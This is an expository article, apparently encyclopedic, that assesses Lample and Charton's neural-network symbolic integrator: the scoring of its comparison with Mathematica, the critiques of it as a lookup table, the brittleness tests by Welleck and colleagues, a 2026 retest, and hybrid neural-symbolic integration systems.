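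The scoring rule could account for much of the 14-percentage-point gap between Mathematica and the network, but the individual answers would be needed to tell how much. With a 30-second limit, Mathematica stopped without an acceptable answer on 64 of the 500 integrals. Lample and Charton did not report how many of the 64 had produced special functions. If all of them had, and all were correct, Mathematica's total would rise from 420 to 484, still below the network's 492 with one candidate. With a three-minute limit, the same assumption would give Mathematica 492 as well, though the network solved 498 with ten candidates. The assumption is extreme, since Mathematica presumably returned some of these integrals unsolved.

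For differential equations, Davis argued that the network had "an entirely unfair advantage". Many common ODEs have solutions that are special functions. The equation

$$x^2y'' + xy' + (x^2-16)\,y = 0,$$

for example, has solutions made of Bessel functions, and Mathematica has to be ready for such cases. The network only ever had to produce elementary functions, which were enough for every test equation. Davis thought that adding special functions would hardly enlarge the search for integrals, since most of the relevant ones take a single argument. But many of those that solve ODEs take two, as Bessel functions do, and he argued that including them would enlarge the search exponentially.

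This argument is weaker than it sounds. Mathematica doesn't search through every possible formula, so a larger vocabulary need not slow it down by nearly that much. Davis reported no measurements of the effect.

The rule about unsolved integrals may have mattered more. Mathematicians often regard an ODE as solved once only an ordinary integral remains. Separating $x$ from $y$ reduces the previous section's equation, which begins with $3xy\cos x$, to such an integral. A program that did this but left the integral unevaluated would have received no credit.

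### What the test left out

Germundsson objected in Quanta Magazine that Lample and Charton had used only two of Mathematica's hundreds of functions, `Integrate` and `DSolve`. He also complained that the training data covered only elementary functions of one variable, "a thin slice of possible expressions". The data included no error functions or Bessel functions, which are common in physics and finance.

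His first complaint is only partly convincing. `Integrate` is the function Wolfram provides for integrals, and a user shouldn't have to know which other tool to try first. But the network had outside help, since it could submit up to 50 candidates and SymPy would pick out a correct one. Mathematica got one call per problem, with no preparation of the input.

In reply to the second complaint, Facebook's researchers said that very simple modifications would let future versions handle special functions. Davis agreed that this was possible in principle. Forward generation could keep answers that contain special functions, and backward generation could differentiate formulas that include them. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, have since adapted Lample and Charton's three methods, along with their own, to produce training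 pairs with special functions. So the data can be produced, but they used it to train models that choose among Maple's integration methods rather than write integrals themselves.

Symbolic parameters are harder to add. The integration problems contained no letter except $x$, so Davis was essentially certain that the network could not find

$$\int\frac{dx}{x^2+a^2} = \frac1a\arctan\frac xa.$$

He wrote that the network fell far short of a high-school calculus student on problems like this. In a newsgroup discussion of Facebook AI's announcement, Fateman said that leaving out parameters "vastly simplifies the problem". One reason is that the form of the answer can depend on a parameter's value. The integral of $1/(x^2+a)$ is an arctangent if $a$ is positive, a logarithm if $a$ is negative and $-1/x$ if $a$ is zero.

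The test also lacked easy problems that look hard. Davis's example was

$$\int\left(\sin^2(e^{e^x})+\cos^2(e^{e^x})\right)dx.$$

The integrand equals 1, so the answer is $x$. Conventional systems routinely simplify such expressions. Backward generation cannot produce them, and forward generation is extremely unlikely to. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its input and so could not have solved such problems. Davis did not consider this a serious flaw in the method, because the researchers could add a simplifier or train the network on deliberately complicated versions of simple formulas. He admitted that his example was artificial, but said the whole task was too. He knew of no application that regularly requires integrating complicated new formulas, a good share of which have elementary integrals.

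These omissions make "outperform Mathematica" too broad a description, since Mathematica can also solve many kinds of problem that the network could not attempt. They do not change the scores on the 500 integrals.

### The arcsine problem and the missing competitors

The first example in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* of an integral that defeated both Mathematica and Matlab was

$$\int\frac{16x^3-42x^2+2x}{\sqrt{-16x^8+112x^7-204x^6+28x^5-x^4+1}}\;dx.$$

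The network solved it with its first candidate. To see how, let $y = 4x^4-14x^3+x^2$. The numerator is then $y'$. Squaring $y$ gives

$$y^2 = 16x^8-112x^7+204x^6-28x^5+x^4,$$

so the expression under the root is $1-y^2$. The integrand is $y'/\sqrt{1-y^2}$, and the integral is $\arcsin y$.

Lample and Charton reported that Mathematica could solve the problem once they had rewritten the expression under the root as $1-(4x^4-14x^3+x^2)^2$. This supports Germundsson's complaint, since Mathematica needed only one algebraic step before the call to `Integrate`. Differentiating the arcsine directly gives this compact form. Presumably the software that prepared the data then multiplied out the square, which hid the pattern from Mathematica. The network had trained on data prepared the same way.

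Fateman thought a general rule for such cases would be easy to program: integrate the numerator to get $y$, compute $1-y^2$ and compare it with the expression under the root. Axiom, a free system that IBM originally developed, could already solve the expanded integral without a new rule. Brent Baccala, a programmer who knew the Risch algorithm well, showed this in videos he posted in Pasechnik's thread in December 2019. Sage could not solve the integral in one step, but Baccala got the answer by guiding it through the Risch algorithm by hand.

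Mathematica may have caught up since then. In 2021, Wolfram's *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* described an add-on called `IntegrateAlgebraic`. One of its methods looks for a substitution that simplifies the expression under a root, which is what this problem needs. The company was then considering building the add-on into `Integrate`. It is unclear whether current versions solve the expanded form.

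One solved example does not show that Axiom is better than the network. Tim Daly, Axiom's lead developer, tried it on randomly generated problems in 2020, and it failed on some of them. He reported this in a message to Lample and Charton, also titled *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*. The more important omission from the comparison was FriCAS, a later offshoot of Axiom that implements more of the Risch algorithm than Mathematica does.

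Yun (2020), in *the "deep learning" "neural network" symbolic integrator*, ran FriCAS on the test problems that Lample and Charton had released. With ten seconds per problem, it solved 89.8% of 7,707 backward-generated integrals. This was higher than Mathematica's 84.0%, though on a different sample, and well below the network's 99.4% with ten candidates. The FriCAS score may be too high, because Yun did not check the answers by differentiating them and found that FriCAS sometimes returned wrong ones during long runs. Waldek Hebisch, another FriCAS developer, had tried to imitate the paper's generator, and FriCAS solved only 78% of the problems he generated. He concluded that Lample and Charton had used easier examples. The difference suggests how much these scores depend on the details of a generator.

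On forward-generated problems, FriCAS instead outperformed the network. It solved 9,980 of 9,986 in 71 seconds, while the network had scored 95.6% on such problems with ten candidates. These problems favour conventional software, as Lample and Charton had said, but Yun's two runs show that the choice of generator determined which system came out ahead.

A much larger experiment confirms that FriCAS can solve many problems that Mathematica cannot. Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, listed every formula up to a certain size and differentiated each one to make an integration problem. In one group of 49,538 problems, Mathematica solved about 96% on the first pass. After longer runs, there were 232 problems that neither Mathematica nor SymPy had solved. FriCAS solved 218 of these, according to a passage that Yun (2026) quoted in *another paper mentions FriCAS*. Mathematica's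 first-pass rate was also much higher than the 84.0% it scored in the 2019 test. Desmond used a newer version and longer time limits, but the problems were also far shorter because they came from formulas of at most eight symbols. The higher rate on these problems fits Davis's view that the 2019 test concentrated on an unusual kind of integral.

Davis accepted that the network had beaten Mathematica and Matlab, but proposed limiting the claim to extremely complicated functions of a single variable whose elementary integral is much shorter and contains no constants except integers from −5 to 5. The limit on constants is a mistake, because it applied only to the leaves of the random formulas, and simplification could combine those constants into larger numbers, such as the 14 in the arcsine answer. With that correction, his narrower claim matches what Lample and Charton tested.

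## Whether the network had learned to integrate

A high score on derivatives of random formulas doesn't show how the network found its answers. Lample told Quanta Magazine that he thought it "tries to find clues in the symbols about what the solution can be", much as people reduce an integral to smaller problems they have seen before. Fateman thought Lample and Charton had built something much less interesting. In the thread that Pasechnik started, he wrote that storing 80 million random expressions and integrating their derivatives was only "a method for looking up expressions in a table".

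### The lookup-table charge

Fateman drew an analogy with factoring. One could multiply 10,000 primes of 50 digits or more in pairs and store the products, up to $10^8$ of them, in a table with their factors. A three-line lookup program would then "factor" these products far faster than Mathematica, and its lead could be made as large as one likes by using primes of 500 or 5,000 digits. But it couldn't factor any number outside the table. Fateman asked whether this was a fair comparison with the integration program.

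The network is not literally a lookup table. A lookup table has no answer for a problem it doesn't contain, but the network's first answer was right for 98.4% of 5,000 held-out backward problems. The network also did well on problems that Lample and Charton's own program hadn't generated. In *Func-JEPA*, Moreno Arcas (2026) differentiated 149 other random formulas and gave the derivatives to the network that Lample and Charton had released. It solved all but one, while SymPy, with ten seconds per problem, solved 71.8%.

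The analogy also leaves out that a derivative usually contains recognisable pieces of the function it came from, which made learning possible. The digits of a product show almost nothing about its factors, so a hundred million solved factoring problems are no help with the next one.

But part of Fateman's objection still holds. The held-out problems and the 149 new ones were all derivatives of random formulas, and the network had trained on millions of such problems, so success on them doesn't show that it could solve other kinds. Fateman didn't object to learning from tables as such. His earlier program, Tilu, did so, as does Rubi, but they store patterns, so an entry for $\int \sin x\,dx$ also covers $\int \sin u\,du$ for any $u$. He doubted that the network would learn such a general rule for the arcsine, even from 80 million examples.

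### Trained on one kind of problem, tested on another

Lample and Charton had partly tested this themselves. They trained four versions of the network on different mixtures of data and tested each on all three kinds of problem. With 50 candidates per problem, the versions solved these shares:

| Training data | Forward problems (%) | Backward problems (%) | By-parts problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
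| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The version trained only on backward data failed on functions as simple as $x^5\sin x$. This was probably also the version that beat Mathematica.

In an appendix to *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton argued that this apparent failure to generalise is "a consequence of data generation". A network trained on backward problems learns that integration shortens formulas, which is wrong for forward problems. The scores on by-parts problems fit this explanation. The answers to these problems are closer in length to backward answers than to forward ones, and the backward-trained version did about twice as well on them as on forward problems. Their remedy was more varied data, and the last row of the table shows that it worked.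 They also suggested that a network could generate new training examples itself.

Davis took the same scores as evidence that the network learned very different techniques from the two kinds of data. He added that the generators would not produce the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one, so nobody had tested the network on such sums.

The two readings differ less than they seem to. Lample and Charton's explanation is convincing, but it implies that the network had learned a fact about the backward data rather than about integration. A student who knows integration by parts can integrate $x^5\sin x$ without expecting the answer to be any particular length. Lample and Charton fixed the problem for the kinds of data they added to the training set. It was still unclear whether the version trained on all three kinds could go beyond them.

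### Small changes, sums and longer problems

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, put that version through a long series of tests. They measured failure as follows. For a problem $f$, let $m_k(f)$ be 0 if at least one of the network's top $k$ candidates has $f$ as its derivative, and 1 if none does. The failure rate over $N$ problems is

$$\text{Fail@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_k(f_i).$$

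Fail@1 is thus the share of problems on which the first answer is wrong, and Fail@50 the share on which all 50 are.

The simplest tests used basic functions with whole-number coefficients up to 100, a range that included 99.4% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data. Other tests used slight variations or sums of problems that the network had already solved.

| Problems | Fail@1 (%) | Fail@10 (%) | Fail@50 (%) |
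|---|---|---|---|
| $kx$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k_1\log(k_2x)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k\,x^{42}$ | 45.5 | 6.1 | 0 |
| $k_1\cos(k_2x)$ | 28.2 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| $k_1e^{k_2x}$ | 30.3 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| A solved held-out problem plus $e^x$ | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| A solved held-out problem times $k$ | 16.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Sum of two solved powers of $x$ | 84.9 | 72.4 | 70.8 |
| Sum of two solved held-out problems | 15.0 | 14.5 | 6.8 |
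| Sum of four solved held-out problems | 79.2 | 69.0 | 52.5 |

Welleck and colleagues counted a problem as solved if SymPy ran out of time while checking it, except in the last column for sums of held-out problems, where they counted timeouts as failures. Most of these rates therefore, if anything, overstate the network's performance. On the other hand, SymPy may have failed to recognise some correct answers.

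The pattern in the first five rows is informative. Integrating $kx$ always means halving $k$. The integral of $k_1\log(k_2x)$ is $k_1x(\log(k_2x)-1)$, which only requires copying the coefficients into the right places. The network did both without error. The other three require dividing one number by another, and there it was unreliable. It integrated $30\cos(39x)$ correctly, but for

$$\int 17\cos(83x)\,dx = \tfrac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$$

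its first answer was $\tfrac{1}{17}\sin(83x)$. It was right about $26x^{42}$ and wrong about $88x^{42}$, for which it proposed $8x^{43}$ instead of $\tfrac{88}{43}x^{43}$.

These could be mistakes in arithmetic, which neural networks of the time were known to be bad at, since the answers have the right form. The errors on sums are harder to explain this way. The network correctly integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ separately, giving $\tfrac{1}{210}x^{210}$ and $\tfrac{1}{765}x^{765}$, but for the integral of their sum it gave $\tfrac{1}{205}x^{205}$, losing a term. Exponents this large were rare in training, so the 84.9% comes from an extreme test. But Welleck and colleagues also added up ordinary held-out problems, each of at most 20 tokens so that the sums would not be unusually long, and the first answer was still wrong for 15.0% of sums of two and 79.2% of sums of four.

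The network had trouble with sums that can be integrated one term at a time, whereas Fateman had attributed Mathematica's failures to sums that cannot.

The network also did worse on longer problems. Using the original generator with more operators, Welleck and colleagues found that its first answer was wrong for 1.6% of problems made from formulas with 1 to 15 operators, the range used in training. The rate rose to 10.7% at 20 operators, 37.1% at 30 and 59.2% at 35. Someone applying the rules of calculus correctly could still solve the longer problems. But the results are also evidence against a lookup table, since the network solved about two in five problems at 35 operators, more than twice the maximum it had trained on.

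To find failures automatically, they wrote a program that alters problems at random, keeps those that the network gets wrong, and alters them again. Starting from a few simple polynomials and changing only the numbers, it collected 1,000 failures in four rounds of about four minutes each. One was the constant $-104$, whose integral is $-104x$. The network's first answer was

$$x^2+2x-(x+25)^2,$$

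which simplifies to $-48x-625$. It had no trouble with $-103$. Welleck and colleagues suspected that even a huge training set contains too few examples of any one type to pin down the rule for it. Many complicated procedures fit those examples about as well as the simple rule does, and nothing in the training forces the network towards the simple one.

### Were the right answers there to be found?

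Beam search can discard the beginning of a correct formula. If that were the main cause of the failures, the network might be better at integration than its scores suggest. Welleck and colleagues therefore classed a failure as a search error if the network gave a correct answer a higher probability than the answers returned but the search missed it, and as a model error if the network gave a wrong answer the higher probability.

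For the problems of the form $k_1e^{k_2x}$, they widened the search to 500 candidates. When all 500 were wrong, the top one had an average probability of 0.94 and the 500 together had 0.994. That left only 0.006 for all other answers, so even if a better search had found a correct one, it would have ranked far below the top wrong one. When a correct answer was among the 500, it was often near the bottom, where probabilities were around 0.0000035.

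They found the same tendency on held-out forward problems. In 91.6% of the cases where the network's first answer was wrong, it gave the stored correct answer a lower score than its own. This figure may somewhat overstate the share of model errors, because the stored answer is only one way of writing the integral and the network could have given another a higher score. Still, most of the failures came from what the network had learned.

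Checking more candidates can hide the problem. Checking 50 removed every failure on $k\,x^{42}$, and checking 500 cut the failures on $k_1e^{k_2x}$ from about 30% to 3%. For sums of two powers, 50 candidates barely helped. The extra checking is also slow. For 3,000 sums of powers, SymPy took about five minutes to check one candidate per problem and more than two hours to check 50.

### A retest in 2026

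Moreno Arcas ran the same released network, with ten candidates per problem, to compare it with a new system. The main test used 300 integrands from families such as polynomials, sums of sines and cosines, and damped oscillations. The network solved 68.7% of them and SymPy 99.3%. On 30 harder integrals that needed substitution or integration by parts, the network solved 27 and SymPy all 30.

Oddly, the network did better on the hard set. Moreno Arcas attributes this to the coefficients in the first set, which were often larger than the small integers in the training formulas. This agrees with Welleck and colleagues' earlier finding that the network could recognise a complicated structure and then get a number wrong. Thirty problems are too few for a precise score, but the gap between the sets is large.

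The network also solved 56.5% of 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest, and 28.0% of 200 from Rubi's collection. Moreno Arcas gave no SymPy scores for these, so it's hard to say how difficult they were. Of 58,104 Rubi problems scanned for the test, 51,687 were unsuitable because they weren't functions of $x$ alone. Davis's complaint that the network couldn't handle functions with other symbols, such as the $a$ in $1/(x^2+a^2)$, therefore applied to most integration problems, at least in Rubi's collection.

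The network also easily outperformed SymPy on the 149 derivatives of random formulas. Together, these results suggest that it had learned patterns that carried over to new formulas, including some that SymPy could not integrate, but that these patterns were less general than the rules of integration. Unlike the rules, they depended on the sizes of numbers and the lengths of formulas.

### Wrong answers and the limits of checking

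The network outputs an answer even when no elementary integral exists, and Davis pointed out that slightly changing a backward-generated problem almost certainly produces one that has no elementary integral. He argued that on a test of enormous random integrands, the network would be wrong nearly every time, while Mathematica would mostly stop without an answer or run out of time. Anyone who considers a wrong answer worse than none would then strongly prefer Mathematica.

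The mathematician Frédéric Gibou similarly worried that the network might not always work. "You need to be confident that it's going to work all the time," he told Quanta Magazine.

Lample and Charton's system uses SymPy to check every candidate and discard the wrong ones, which is a good answer to Davis's criticism but a weaker one to Gibou's. Checking protects the user from a false integral, but it can't supply a correct one when the network fails to find it. After a failure on something as easy as $88x^{42}$, the user has no way to predict where the network will fail next.

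The check is also limited because SymPy can't always determine whether two formulas are equal. The system therefore needs a powerful simplifier, the kind of conventional software it was supposed to outperform. Welleck and colleagues dropped all problems with hyperbolic functions because SymPy simplified them poorly.

Moreno Arcas ran into the same difficulty with 400 of Lample and Charton's differential equations, 200 first-order and 200 second-order. SymPy could not confirm the reference solutions to 29.5% of the first-order equations and 18.5% of the second-order ones. Almost all the reference solutions passed a numerical test, so an exact check would have rejected many correct answers. Moreno Arcas instead substituted each solution into its equation at many points and accepted it if the error was tiny, which is strong evidence that a solution is correct but not proof. By that test, the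 network solved 94.5% of the first-order and 91.5% of the second-order equations, against 62% and 32% for SymPy.

### Neural networks inside algebra software

Lample and Charton ended their paper by suggesting that conventional systems might benefit from neural components. Germundsson, of Wolfram, expected much the same and told Quanta Magazine that neural networks would be "one of many tools". Most later research has gone in this direction. The reason, as Shafiq and colleagues explain, is that even an exceptional network won't be right every time, and users choose computer algebra because it is exact.

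One approach is to have a network choose the method and an algorithm do the calculation. Barket, England and Gerhard did this in 2025 with models they trained to choose among Maple's integration methods. A poor choice may waste time or produce a clumsy formula, but Maple still does the integration. In AlphaIntegrator, which Mert Ünsal, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev introduced in 2024, a transformer selects a rule for each step and a symbolic program applies it. Moreno Arcas presents such systems as a response to the brittleness that Welleck and colleagues found. They also return to the approach of Slagle's SAINT, with a trained network in place of his hand-written heuristics for what to try next.

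Moreno Arcas's own system, Func-JEPA, combines the two differently. It represents each function as a list of 256 numbers, predicts the corresponding list for the integral, and converts that list into a formula. Conventional code adjusts the constants, and SymPy has to confirm the result. The basic system solved 77.3% of the 300 test integrands. Splitting sums into terms, integrating by parts, making substitutions and a few other additions raised this to 91.7%, well above Lample and Charton's network but below SymPy's 99.3%. On the 30 harder integrals it solved only 66.7%, and on the Rubi problems 16.5%. Moreno Arcas concluded that computer algebra remains more reliable where an exact formula exists.

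In 2019, Davis wrote that there was "no reason whatever to suppose" that neural systems would supersede symbolic ones in the foreseeable future. Seven years later, these specialised integrators had not done so, but they are a weak test of his forecast because they are small; Moreno Arcas trained Func-JEPA on a laptop. By then, general-purpose language models had become far better at mathematics, and they can write and run programs that call SymPy. A model that does this still relies on the symbolic system for the calculation, but it can choose the method and rewrite the problem. Mathematica had needed only such a rewriting to solve the arcsine integral in Lample and Charton's paper.
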